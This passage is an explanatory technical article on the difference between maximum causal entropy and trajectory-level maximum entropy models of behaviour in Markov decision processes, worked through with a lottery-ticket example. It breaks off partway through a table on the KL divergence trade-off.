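# Maximum causal entropy and trajectory-level maximum entropy when outcomes are random

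## Background: random outcomes, entropy and one gamble

A maximum-entropy model of behaviour predicts what an agent will do by assuming that the agent favours rewarding outcomes and otherwise acts as randomly as possible. Researchers use such models to infer what people want from their actions, a problem called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Engineers also use them to train robot controllers.

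A trajectory-level model spreads probability over whole episodes, from the first state to the last. A causal model spreads it only over the agent's choices, given the information the agent had when making each one. Brian Ziebart and colleagues published the trajectory-level version for IRL in 2008, and Ziebart set out the causal version in his 2010 doctoral thesis. The two models make identical predictions when nothing is left to chance, but when outcomes are random their predictions can differ, even for a choice as simple as whether to buy a lottery ticket.

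### States, actions and paths

Both versions start from a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical description of an agent that makes choices in steps. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) defines an MDP by its states, actions, distribution over starting states, reward function, dynamics, horizon (the number of steps) and a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. The dynamics are the probabilities P(s'|s,a) that the environment moves to state s' after the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

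*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses a small MDP in which a machine is either good or worn. Keeping a good machine earns 1, and half the time it wears out. Keeping a worn machine earns 0.2, and it stays worn. Replacing the machine costs 0.5 and always produces a good one. The owner decides whether to keep or replace the machine, but whether a good machine wears out is random.

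A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory, or path, is the full sequence of states and actions in one episode, and its probability is a product:

P(path) = P(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × P(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × P(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

Suppose the owner keeps a good machine 90% of the time and replaces a worn one 80% of the time. Starting from a good machine, the path "keep, it wears out, replace, it is good again" has probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.36. The owner's policy sets the action terms, 0.9 and 0.8, but can't change the dynamics terms, 0.5 and 1. The two kinds of maximum-entropy model differ mainly in whether they treat the dynamics terms as fixed.

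A policy can still respond to a random outcome after it happens. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, distinguish a policy from a plan, which is a list of actions fixed in advance. An owner with a policy can wait until the machine is worn and then replace it, but no policy can respond to wear that has not happened yet.

Each path has a total reward (0.5 for the machine path above, ignoring discounting). The expected return of a policy is the average of these totals, weighted by each path's probability. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

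### The ticket

Now take an episode with a single choice. "Safe" pays 1 for certain. "Ticket" pays 5 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 0.5. If q is the probability that the policy buys the ticket, there are three possible paths:

| Path | Payoff | Action term | Dynamics term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 − q | 1 | 1 − q |
| Ticket, win | 5 | q | 0.1 | 0.1q |
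| Ticket, lose | 0 | q | 0.9 | 0.9q |

The expected return is (1 − q) + 0.5q = 1 − 0.5q, which is highest when the agent never buys (q = 0). The winning path has a probability of at most 0.1, which it reaches when the agent always buys (q = 1).

The reward depends on the state the agent reaches after the random outcome, and is 5 in the winning state and 0 in the losing state. Assigning the average reward, 0.5, to buying a ticket instead would leave every policy's expected return unchanged. But both ticket paths would then have the same reward, so a model that ranks paths by reward would not rank a win above a loss, and maximum causal entropy and trajectory-level maximum entropy would no longer disagree in this example.

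Gleave and Toyer use a similar gamble, simplified from one in Ziebart's thesis. Their agent can reach a goal with certainty by going through an extra state, or take a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends somewhere bad.

### Entropy, divergence and the least committed guess

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

With natural logarithms, a fair coin has entropy 0.693 and a fair die has entropy log 6 = 1.79. The ticket's draw, with a 0.1 chance of winning and a 0.9 chance of losing, has entropy 0.325, which is lower than the coin's because the outcome is easier to predict. A certain outcome has entropy 0. The entropy of a two-stage process is the entropy of the first stage plus the average entropy of the second. An episode of an MDP alternates between the agent's choices and the environment's random draws, so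 the entropy of a whole path is the sum of the entropy from both sources.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution p departs from a reference q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

Someone convinced that the ticket always wins holds the distribution (1, 0), while the true one is (0.1, 0.9). The divergence is log 10, about 2.30. For someone who thinks the odds are even, it is 0.51. Swapping the two distributions changes that 0.51 to 0.37, so the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. If p gives any probability to an outcome that q rules out, the divergence is infinite. The divergence can therefore be finite when beliefs about a random environment are wrong, but it is always infinite when beliefs about a deterministic one are wrong.

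The maximum-entropy principle is a rule for choosing a distribution when more than one fits the known facts. In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, Jaynes (1957) proposed choosing the one with the highest entropy, which he described as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". His standard illustration, from lectures he gave at Brandeis in 1962, appears in Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables*. The problem is to assign a probability to each face of a die on the next toss, given only that its past tosses averaged 4.5 instead of the 3.5 expected of a fair die.

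Putting half the probability on 4 and half on 5 fits the average, but it also rules out a 6 without any evidence. Its entropy is 0.693. The maximum-entropy distribution has entropy 1.61 and gives the faces from 1 to 6 probabilities of roughly 5%, 8%, 11%, 17%, 24% and 35%. These are proportional to exp(0.371 × n) for face n. In general, maximising entropy with the average of some quantity fixed gives probabilities proportional to an exponential of that quantity. This is why models of behaviour often contain exponentiated rewards.

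Gleave and Toyer mention a second justification, based on a game. A forecaster chooses a distribution, and an adversary chooses the true one from those that fit the facts. The forecaster's loss is minus the log of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. The maximum-entropy distribution minimizes the worst-case expected loss. For the die, its expected loss is 1.61 under every true distribution with mean 4.5, because its log-probabilities are linear in the number rolled, so their average depends only on the mean. A forecaster who assigned all the probability to 4 and 5 would incur an infinite loss the first time a 6 came up.

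According to *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, a summary from the Santa Fe Institute Press, Jaynes wanted inference to rest on all and only the information available. This is straightforward for a die of unknown bias, but an MDP combines known and unknown probabilities. An observer may know very little about the agent's habits, but the ticket's odds are given as part of the problem, so they don't need to be inferred.

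### Why anyone adds entropy to a decision

The best policy in the ticket problem always takes Safe, so it has zero entropy. Rewarding randomness therefore needs a justification.

One reason is that people make mistakes. If a model assumes that the agent always maximises expected return, a single ticket purchase in a thousand episodes has probability zero under the payoffs above, and so does the whole record. The model therefore rules out those payoffs. Gleave and Toyer describe the causal version of IRL as treating the demonstrator as maximising return plus a bonus for randomising between actions. The odd purchase then counts as a random slip, and every set of demonstrations has a nonzero probability. They think this matters for modelling humans, "who frequently deviate from optimality in complex tasks". However, choices made for a motive that the reward function leaves out, such as enjoying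 the draw, also count as slips.

The temperature, α, sets how much entropy counts relative to reward. For a single choice between guaranteed payoffs, maximising expected reward plus α times entropy gives each option a probability proportional to exp(reward/α). With payoffs of 1 and 0, the agent picks the better option 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 52% at 10 and 99.995% at 0.1. Levine (2018) points out in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that rescaling the rewards can replace the temperature, and that the solution approaches the ordinary reward-maximising one as the temperature approaches 0. Doubling every payoff has the same effect on behaviour as halving the temperature, so the units of reward matter in these models, unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning. The temperature is 1 unless stated otherwise.

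Entropy also keeps a learner exploring. Rawat's example is Soft Actor-Critic (Haarnoja and colleagues, 2018), which adds an entropy bonus to the return and so penalises deterministic policies. The learner then explores without a separate schedule of random moves. An agent that has to discover the ticket's odds by playing will lose on its first purchase nine times in ten. If it then always takes Safe, it never finds out that the ticket can pay 5. The bonus keeps it buying occasionally. Each of these purchases lowers its return by 0.5 on average and they only confirm that Safe was better, but the agent could not have known that in advance.

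The third reason is more abstract, and it is where the trouble with chance is easiest to see. If planning is a kind of probabilistic inference, then the whole toolbox of approximate inference becomes available for planning. Nuijten and colleagues trace this approach, planning as inference, to work by Attias in 2003 and by Toussaint and Storkey in 2006. Levine's tutorial gives a standard form of it. At each step it adds a yes-or-no "optimality" variable O, with

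P(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s,a))

and then asks which paths are probable, supposing that O = 1 at every step. Nothing forces the exponential here. Rawat calls it a modelling assumption, chosen so that the answer matches reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus.

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the rewards in this formula must not be positive. Levine therefore subtracts the largest reward from all of them. In the ticket problem, this turns payoffs of 1, 5 and 0 into −4, 0 and −5. A win is then "optimal" with probability 1, the safe payoff with probability 0.018 and a loss with probability 0.007. The subtraction multiplies every path's weight by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalized to sum to 1.

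Bayes' rule now gives the path posterior:

P(path | O = 1 throughout) ∝ P(s₀) × (product of the dynamics terms) × exp(total reward)

There are no action terms because Levine starts from a uniform prior over actions. The remaining expression is the probability that the environment would produce the path, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the path's reward. If the dynamics are deterministic, that probability is the same for every feasible path from a given start, so only reward makes one path more likely than another.

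### May a good ending count as evidence?

A cruder form of the same idea is to collect many episodes of the ticket problem, keep only those that paid 5, and copy what the agent did in them. Every one of those episodes began with a ticket. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) distinguishes this filter, which conditions on success, from the path posterior, which keeps every path and weights it by exponentiated reward. The path posterior still uses the ending of an episode to revise beliefs about its beginning.

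That reasoning is valid for an observer working backward from the outcome. An observer who learns that an episode paid 5 can be certain that the agent bought the ticket. But the agent doesn't know the outcome when it chooses, and buying the ticket gives it only the chance of winning set by the odds. The question is whether the fact that a path ended well may count as evidence about the choice that began it.

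In the trajectory-level version, conditioning on high reward changes the probabilities of everything uncertain in the path, including the random draw as well as the agent's choice. In Levine's account, this amounts to assuming that the agent controls the dynamics as well as its own actions, and is penalized for departing from the true dynamics. Nuijten and colleagues call the result optimistic inference and list it as a known problem for planning as inference, because the posterior shifts towards paths on which the agent reaches the goal by luck, even when its actions make such luck unlikely.

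The causal version fixes the ticket's probability of winning at 0.1 and varies only the policy. It maximises causal entropy, which measures the randomness of each action given what the agent knew when it acted, and so excludes the randomness of the ticket's outcome. The possible win still affects the choice, but only through its true probability.

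## Choosing the objective: five entropies that differ under chance

Different authors use "maximum entropy over trajectories", or phrases very close to it, for several different quantities. In the ticket problem, with the same payoffs and odds, the agent buys 98% of the time under one reading, 46% under another, and never under a third.

The objectives differ in which kinds of uncertainty they count as entropy and in whether they let the optimiser change the odds of the random draws as well as the policy. Causal entropy also depends on what the agent could have known when it acted.

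### What the agent knew and what came out later

Number the steps of an episode from 1 to n, and write Sₜ and Aₜ for the state and action at step t. There are two natural ways to give the probability of an action:

P(Aₜ | S₁…Sₜ, A₁…Aₜ₋₁)

P(Aₜ | S₁…Sₙ, A₁…Aₜ₋₁)

The first conditions each choice on the states up to that moment, while the second conditions it on the whole sequence of states, including later ones that the choice partly caused.

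In the machine example, the owner keeps a good machine 90% of the time, which is the first kind of probability. The second kind doesn't describe how the owner decides. It is the probability that the owner kept the machine, as judged by an observer who also knows the next state. If the machine is worn at the next step, that probability is 1, because a replacement is always good. If the machine is good, the probability is 0.45/0.55, or 82%.

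Multiplying the first kind of probability over all the steps gives the causally conditioned probability of the actions:

P(A||S) = P(A₁ | S₁) × P(A₂ | S₁, S₂, A₁) × P(A₃ | S₁, S₂, S₃, A₁, A₂) × …

The double bar in P(A||S) distinguishes it from the ordinary conditional probability P(A|S), which is the product of the second kind. (It is unrelated to the double bar in the KL divergence.) If the policy depends only on the current state, P(A||S) is the product of the action terms π(aₜ|sₜ). The matching factor for the environment, P(S||A), is the product of the dynamics terms, in which each state depends only on earlier states and actions. The probability of a path is P(A||S) × P(S||A).

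Causal entropy is the average of −log P(A||S), which works out as a sum over steps:

H(A||S) = Σ H(Aₜ | S₁…Sₜ, A₁…Aₜ₋₁)

The ordinary conditional entropy H(A|S) is the same sum, except that each term conditions on all n states. For the owner's first choice, the causal entropy is 0.325, and the entropy is 0.261 when the next state is also given.

### Channels with feedback

Communication engineers met this problem first, in channels with feedback. The sender sees what the receiver got and can choose the next symbol accordingly, so the sent and received sequences influence each other. The usual measure of dependence between two sequences is mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about one from learning the other. It is misleading when there is feedback because it is the same in both directions.

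Suppose a line is so noisy that every received bit is a fair coin flip, whatever the sender transmits. The sender transmits each received bit as the next bit. After 100 bits, the sent and received sequences share 99 bits of mutual information, although no message can get through.

Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, work through an example with the same structure and trace the remedy back to Hans Marko. In the 1960s Marko split the information passing between two interacting systems into two directed flows, and tried out the theory on the social behaviour of two monkeys. James Massey gave the idea its present form in 1990. The directed information from X to Y is

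I(X→Y) = Σ I(X₁…Xₜ ; Yₜ | Y₁…Yₜ₋₁)

Each term measures how much the inputs so far reveal about the current output, beyond what earlier outputs revealed. On the noisy line, every term from sender to receiver is zero, and all 99 bits flow the other way. Massey showed that the capacity of a channel with feedback is at most the largest achievable directed information per symbol. According to *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025), Massey objected that the standard textbook formula for a memoryless channel could not represent feedback.

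In 1998, Gerhard Kramer supplied the conditioning rule that if x influences y, then y at time t should depend on x only up to time t. *Relating Granger causality to directed information theory for networks of stochastic processes* (2009) credits Kramer with the name "causal conditioning" and with the corresponding entropy. The same rule applies to horse-race betting, because a tip that arrives after a race can't help a gambler bet on it. Tsur and colleagues report that directed information measures how much faster a gambler's wealth can grow with side information that arrives as the races go on.

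Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) moved from channels to agents in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. They treat the actions as the sequence to predict and the states as side information revealed one at a time. They object that existing conditional maximum-entropy models assume all the side information is available from the start. The journal version, *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013), describes the task more generally as estimating an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. Here the agent is the unknown process and the environment is the known one.

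### Splitting the entropy of a path

The logarithm of a path's probability is a sum of environment terms and agent terms:

log P(path) = log P(s₁) + Σ log P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) + Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

Averaging over paths and changing the sign gives the chain rule for path entropy:

H(S,A) = H(S₁) + Σ H(Sₜ₊₁|Sₜ,Aₜ) + H(A||S)

The first term is the uncertainty about the starting state, which the policy cannot affect and which is zero if the start is fixed. The second is the transition entropy, the uncertainty in the environment's draws, and the third is the causal entropy. An agent that buys the ticket half the time has a causal entropy of 0.693. The draw has an entropy of 0.325 and happens in half the episodes, so it adds 0.163, making the path entropy 0.856.

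The policy affects how often each state-action pair occurs, but not the probabilities of the next state given that pair. The transition entropy therefore depends on the policy, so maximising path entropy is not the same as maximising causal entropy. In a deterministic environment the transition entropy is zero and the two objectives are the same.

Gleave and Toyer derive the same split with a discount factor on every term. The discounted total is a weighted sum of one-step entropies and no longer the Shannon entropy of a distribution over paths, but it still splits into the agent's part and the environment's.

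Conditioning on the future can only lower the entropy of the actions, so H(A|S) ≤ H(A||S). The proof compares the two sums step by step. At each step the difference is

H(Aₜ | S₁…Sₜ, A₁…Aₜ₋₁) − H(Aₜ | S₁…Sₙ, A₁…Aₜ₋₁)

This equals the average KL divergence of the action probabilities that use the later states from those that don't. A KL divergence is never negative. Because log x ≤ x − 1,

−D(p‖q) = Σ p log(q/p) ≤ Σ p (q/p − 1) ≤ 0

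So every step's difference is at least zero, and so is their sum.

Massey also found what the total gap measures. The "conservation law" that Tsur and colleagues present says that the mutual information between two sequences is the sum of the directed flows each way. Applied to states and actions, it gives

H(A||S) − H(A|S) = I(A;S) − I(S→A)

and the right-hand side is the information that flows from the actions to later states. If the states were the weather, which the agent can watch but not affect, the gap would be zero. In the ticket problem the outcome always reveals the choice, so the gap is as large as it can be. With an even chance of buying, H(A||S) is 0.693 and H(A|S) is 0. Conditioning on the whole state sequence therefore does its damage precisely where actions have consequences, which is the usual reason for studying decisions in the first place.

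### Five objectives and one ticket

ρ is the product of a path's dynamics terms, which is 1 for Safe, 0.1 for a win and 0.9 for a loss. Each objective below adds a different entropy to the expected reward. In the first two, the optimiser can choose any distribution p over the possible paths. In the other three, it can choose only a policy, and the path probabilities follow from that policy and the true dynamics.

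- (a) Free path entropy is −Σ p log p. It ignores the dynamics, except that impossible paths stay impossible, and it conditions on nothing but the starting state.
- (b) Relative path entropy is −Σ p log(p/ρ). It measures p against the dynamics, so that distorting the odds has a cost. Its maximiser is the path posterior.
- (c) Enforced path entropy is H(S,A), the Shannon entropy of paths when every draw has its true odds. States count as part of the uncertainty and not as something already known.
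- (d) Causal entropy is H(A||S). Each action is conditional on the states and actions up to that moment.
- (e) Hindsight entropy is H(A|S). Each action is conditional on the whole state sequence, future included.

We can work out all five with the exponential rule for a single choice. For free path entropy, the options are the three paths, with weights e¹ = 2.72 for Safe, e⁵ = 148.4 for a win and e⁰ = 1 for a loss. The two ticket paths have a combined weight of 149.4 out of 152.1, so the probability of buying the ticket is 0.982.

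Relative path entropy multiplies those weights by ρ. They become 2.72, 14.84 and 0.9, and the ticket's share falls to 15.74/18.46, or 0.853.

Under the remaining three objectives, the agent chooses between the two actions, and Safe always has a value of 1. Under enforced path entropy, the value of buying is its expected payoff plus the entropy of the draw, 0.5 + 0.325 = 0.825, so the agent buys with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.175)) = 0.456. Causal entropy leaves out the entropy of the draw, so buying has a value of 0.5 and the agent buys with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.5)) = 0.378. Hindsight entropy is zero for every policy, because whether the agent bought can be inferred from the final state. The agent therefore maximizes expected payoff alone and never buys.

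| Objective | Safe | Ticket, win | Ticket, lose | Probability of buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Free path entropy | 0.018 | 0.976 | 0.007 | 0.982 |
| (b) Relative path entropy | 0.147 | 0.804 | 0.049 | 0.853 |
| (c) Enforced path entropy | 0.544 | 0.046 | 0.411 | 0.456 |
| (d) Causal entropy | 0.622 | 0.038 | 0.340 | 0.378 |
| (e) Hindsight entropy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows describe distributions that no agent can produce. A policy can reach the winning path at most 10% of the time, but these rows assign it probabilities of 98% and 80%. An agent that bought with probability 0.853 would win in 8.5% of episodes.

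If p keeps the true dynamics, p/ρ is the product of the action terms, so relative path entropy equals causal entropy. Rows (b) and (d) therefore maximise the same quantity, but the path posterior does so over every distribution on paths, and the causal model only over those that some policy can produce. Rows (a) and (c) differ in the same way, with Shannon entropy as the quantity. Fixing the draw at its true probabilities lowers the probability of buying from 0.853 to 0.378 in one pair and from 0.982 to 0.456 in the other.

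When the dynamics are deterministic and the start state is fixed, every distribution over the possible paths has a policy that produces it, and ρ is 1 for every path. The first four objectives then agree. Hindsight entropy still differs from them, because in many deterministic environments the next state reveals the action, so H(A|S) is zero whatever the agent does.

### Two faults that look alike

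The bias towards risk often attributed to trajectory-level models covers two separate faults. Enforced path entropy gives an action a bonus for having an unpredictable outcome, regardless of what the outcomes are worth. Relative path entropy gives no such bonus, but the model overstates the probability of good outcomes.

Three variants of the ticket show the faults separately. In the numbered draw, the odds and payoffs stay the same, but the final state also records which of 100 balls was drawn, ten of them being winners. In the coin variant, a fair coin replaces the ticket and pays 1 on either side. The jackpot pays 50 with probability 0.01, so the expected payoff is still 0.5. The table gives the probability of taking the gamble instead of Safe.

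| Objective | Ticket | Numbered draw | Coin | Jackpot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Free path entropy | 0.982 | 0.998 | 0.667 | almost 1 |
| (b) Relative path entropy | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0.5 | almost 1 |
| (c) Enforced path entropy | 0.456 | 0.984 | 0.667 | 0.391 |
| (d) Causal entropy | 0.378 | 0.378 | 0.5 | 0.378 |
| (e) Hindsight entropy | 0 | 0 | any value | 0 |

Numbering the balls raises the entropy of the draw from 0.325 to log 100 = 4.61. Under enforced path entropy, an agent that usually declined the ticket now nearly always buys it, although nothing relevant to its reward has changed. A modeller who uses this objective must therefore consider how finely the state description records irrelevant noise. The path posterior doesn't have this problem, because splitting an outcome into ten also splits its probability among the ten.

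The coin isolates the noise bonus, because both options pay exactly 1 but an agent using the enforced path entropy still chooses the coin twice as often. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) reports the same ratio for agents that maximise the entropy of their future actions and states. An action that can lead to two different states gets twice the weight of one that leads to a single state. When the coefficient on state entropy is zero, the same formulas describe an agent that maximises only the entropy of its actions.

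The jackpot shrinks the noise bonus but increases the optimism. A 1% chance has an entropy of only 0.056, so the noise bonus nearly vanishes and the enforced path entropy gives close to the causal answer. The path posterior multiplies 0.01 by e⁵⁰, so its policy buys almost every time. The entropy of a draw depends only on its probabilities and can't exceed the log of the number of outcomes, so high enough stakes will always outweigh it. The effect of optimism grows exponentially with the prize and has no such limit.

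Free path entropy has both faults. Its noise bonus is also cruder, because it counts the possible outcomes and ignores how likely each one is. A coin that landed heads 999 times in 1,000 would still get two thirds of the probability under (a), but barely more than half under (c).

Gleave and Toyer treat the two faults separately. Their warning about actions with uncertain outcomes concerns the Shannon entropy of paths with the dynamics enforced. They discuss risk-seeking under a different model, the path posterior, in which an agent can in effect incur a "log cost" to pick the outcome it wants.

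The distinction is harder to find in Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues' *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018). They write down the path posterior and observe that an agent it describes maximises reward plus Σ log P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ), which they call a bias. They then credit causal entropy with removing the "bonus entropy" from noisy dynamics, so that policies no longer steer the agent towards the most random parts of the environment.

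The log-probability of the outcome acts as a penalty in the objective because it is never positive. A win has probability 0.1 and a penalty of 2.303, while a loss has probability 0.9 and a penalty of 0.105. Under the true odds, the average penalty for buying a ticket is 0.1 × 2.303 + 0.9 × 0.105 = 0.325, which equals the entropy of the draw. For any policy evaluated under those odds, the penalty therefore cancels the bonus from the draw's entropy and leaves only the causal entropy. The path posterior isn't constrained to the true odds. It can put very little probability on losing and most of it on winning, where the reward after the penalty is still 5 − 2.303 = 2.697.

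### Who means which

The name a paper gives its objective doesn't reliably show which entropy it maximises. *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) maximises "trajectory entropy", meaning (c), the entropy of whole paths under the true dynamics. Its agent has no reward and is meant to explore, so unpredictable paths are the goal and the noise bonus seems appropriate. The paper distinguishes trajectory entropy from "visitation entropy", which measures how evenly the agent spreads its visits over states and actions at each step. *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023) also maximises the entropy of paths under the policy and dynamics together.

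*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) uses "trajectory entropy" to mean the entropy of the action sequence given the whole sequence of state representations, which is close to (e). Its agent minimises this entropy to make its behaviour simple and predictable.

"Causal entropy" is ambiguous too. In work on "causal entropic forces", a proposal that physical systems move so as to keep many futures open, it means the entropy of the trajectories that could follow from the present state. Kappen (2013) objects in *Comment* that if the noise is equally strong in every state, this entropy is the same wherever the system starts, so the supposed force is zero. The chain rule gives a similar result for agents. If every action in every state has an equally noisy outcome, the transition entropy is constant, so enforced path entropy and causal entropy lead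 to the same policy, though the path posterior can still be optimistic.

For IRL, Ziebart and colleagues argue against a model that starts as a conditional random field, a standard model that predicts one sequence from another, which it treats as fully known. To use it when the future is unknown, one weights each possible future by its probability and its exponentiated reward, and sums over them. In an MDP, when the probabilities come from the true dynamics, this gives the policy of the path posterior, (b).

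Osa and colleagues say instead that standard maximum-entropy IRL implicitly uses H(A|S), which is (e). This is hard to reconcile with the deterministic case, where H(A|S) is often zero for every policy. Maximising it could not then single one out, but the standard method gives a definite distribution over paths. It seems better to describe the method as conditioning on information from the future than as maximising H(A|S).

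### Guarantees, endless episodes and convexity

Causal entropy avoids the two faults, but there is another reason to choose it, which comes from the forecasting game that justified Jaynes's principle for the die. In a version of the game adapted to sequences, the forecaster predicts each action from the states and actions revealed so far, and an adversary may choose any policy consistent with the known feature averages. Ziebart and colleagues, who adapted the game, prove that the maximum causal entropy policy minimises the forecaster's worst-case expected log loss if the dynamics are known. They add that maximising conditional or joint entropy and then summing out the future states does not guarantee this.

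Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2024) point out in *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* that the usual maximum-entropy formulation over paths generally fails on an infinite horizon. If the agent keeps making random choices forever, any one endless path typically has probability zero, and there is no finite −Σ p log p to maximise. Discounted causal entropy stays finite because it adds up one-step entropies with shrinking weights. With two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, it can't exceed 0.693/(1 − 0.9) = 6.93. A similar discounted sum can include the transition entropies, so an infinite horizon rules out the Shannon entropy of complete paths but not every objective with a noise bonus.

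Computational convenience is a weaker argument for causal entropy than it may appear, because whether a problem is convex depends on the variables used to express it. In a convex problem, any local optimum is a global one. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023) describes maximising the entropy of an MDP as nonconvex, whereas a convex program can maximise causal entropy. But Anahtarci and colleagues find that even the causal problem is nonconvex in the policy when it must match discounted feature averages. It becomes convex when they rewrite it in terms of occupation measures, the discounted share of time spent on each state–action pair.

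The same rewriting works for enforced path entropy. The transition entropy of each state–action pair is a fixed number, so it enters the objective as a reward does. This lets Tiapkin and colleagues find their exploration policy by solving an ordinary entropy-regularised problem with the transition entropy as the reward.

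## Computing the trajectory-level policy and seeing its optimism

For a single ticket, we can find the path posterior by listing the three possible paths and weighting each one. Longer episodes have too many paths to list. If an agent has two actions at each step and each action has two possible outcomes, a 20-step episode has about a trillion paths. But many of those paths pass through the same states, and the prospects from a given state don't depend on how the agent got there. So we only need to work out how good the rest of the episode is likely to be from each state, starting at the last step and moving backward.

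### Backward messages

Levine derives the policy from two probabilities, called backward messages because the algorithm passes them from each step to the one before. Each is the probability that every step from t to the end is "optimal", as defined by the yes-or-no variable O. The message βₜ(s,a) is this probability given that the agent is in state s and takes action a. The message βₜ(s) is conditioned only on the state, so it averages over the actions.

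1. At the final step T, only one reward is left, so β_T(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)).
2. Averaging over the |A| actions, which are equally likely under the prior, gives βₜ(s) = (1/|A|) Σ βₜ(s,a).
3. One step earlier, both the current step and the rest of the episode have to be optimal, so βₜ(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)) × Σ P(s'|s,a) βₜ₊₁(s'), where the sum is over next states.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 back to the start, Bayes' rule gives the policy. The probability of each action is its message βₜ(s,a) divided by the sum of the messages for all actions in that state.

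The policy needs no messages from the past. Given the current state, whether earlier steps were optimal says nothing more about the current action.

Taking logarithms turns these probabilities into values. Let Q(s,a) be the log of the state–action message, and let V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a) be the soft value, a smoothed maximum over the actions. Step 3 then becomes

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log E[exp V(s')]

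where the expectation uses the true dynamics. The policy is π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)). (The soft value sums over actions where the message averages. This adds log |A| per remaining step, which cancels if every state offers the same number of actions. Otherwise, summing favours states with more options.)

The last term is the log-mean-exp backup. It exponentiates, sums and takes the log over the environment's random outcomes, just as the soft value does over the agent's actions, except that it weights each outcome by its probability. The agent can pick the best action but not the best outcome, so a smoothed maximum makes sense only for actions.

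### What the ticket is worth

The ticket's reward arrives with the final state, so V is 5 after a win, 0 after a loss and 1 after Safe. The choice itself earns nothing, and the backup gives

Q(Safe) = log e¹ = 1

Q(Ticket) = log(0.1 × e⁵ + 0.9 × e⁰) = log 15.74 = 2.76

The ticket's expected payoff is only 0.5, but the policy buys it with probability 15.74/(15.74 + 2.72) = 0.853. Listing the paths gives the same probability.

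The probability theory is correct. With the payoffs shifted down by 5 as before, Safe is "optimal" with probability 0.018 and the ticket with probability 0.106. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, take this reading literally and treat rewards as the log-probabilities of an event the agent should bring about. An agent that cared only about such an event, with these probabilities, would be right to buy the ticket. But if the aim is a high average payoff, the calculation averages the wrong quantity, the exponential of the payoff. The win contributes 14.84 of the 15.74 inside the logarithm, although it happens one time in ten.

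### Posterior dynamics

Bayes' rule also gives the posterior dynamics, which are the transition probabilities conditional on optimality:

P(s'|s,a, O = 1 from here on) = P(s'|s,a) × exp V(s') / E[exp V(s')]

The model reweights each outcome's probability by its exponentiated value. For the ticket, the chance of winning rises from its true value of 0.1 to 14.84/15.74 = 0.94. If the starting state is random, its distribution also shifts towards good starts, as Levine notes. This second shift doesn't affect the policy, which takes the current state as given, but it does affect the model's predictions about whole episodes.

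The model predicts a much higher return than its policy earns. Under the posterior dynamics, a ticket pays 0.943 × 5 = 4.71 on average, so the predicted return is 0.147 × 1 + 0.853 × 4.71 = 4.17. Under the true dynamics, a ticket pays 0.5 on average, so the same policy earns 0.147 × 1 + 0.853 × 0.5 = 0.57. This is less than the return from always choosing Safe, which is 1, or from tossing a coin between the two actions, which is 0.75.

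Better information about the ticket would not help, because the calculation already uses the correct odds. An agent that had watched a million draws would still buy 85% of the time. This makes the fault easy to mistake for bad luck or a poor model of the environment. One way to detect it is to run the policy in a simulator with the true dynamics and compare the average return with the predicted return.

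The fault can also be too small to notice. Suppose the owner has a good machine and two decisions left. At the last decision, a good machine has a soft value of log(e¹ + e^−0.5) = 1.20 and a worn one has a soft value of log(e^0.2 + e^−0.5) = 0.60. Keeping the machine now has a value of 1.95 if we combine these soft values by log-mean-exp, and 1.90 if we use an ordinary average. Under the posterior dynamics, the machine stays good with probability 0.65 instead of 0.5. But the owner keeps the machine with probability 0.776 instead of 0.769, a difference that would take thousands of observed decisions to detect. The difference is small because a worn machine is only slightly worse than a good one here.

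### Choosing the odds for a fee

An exact identity lies behind Levine's picture of an agent that controls the dynamics but pays a penalty for changing them. Write p for the true distribution over next states and q for any alternative. Then

log E_p[exp V] = max over q of { E_q[V] − D(q‖p) }

The left side is the log-mean-exp value. On the right, the agent chooses any probabilities q and receives the expected value under q minus the KL divergence of q from the true probabilities.

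The proof takes two lines. Let q* be the posterior dynamics, so that p × exp V = q* × E_p[exp V]. Then for any q,

E_q[V] − D(q‖p) = E_q[log(p × exp V / q)] = log E_p[exp V] − D(q‖q*)

The last divergence is never negative and is zero only when q = q*. The best odds to choose are therefore the posterior dynamics, and the best net result is the log-mean-exp value. For the ticket, the trade-off looks like this:

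| Chosen chance of winning | Expected payoff | KL charge | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
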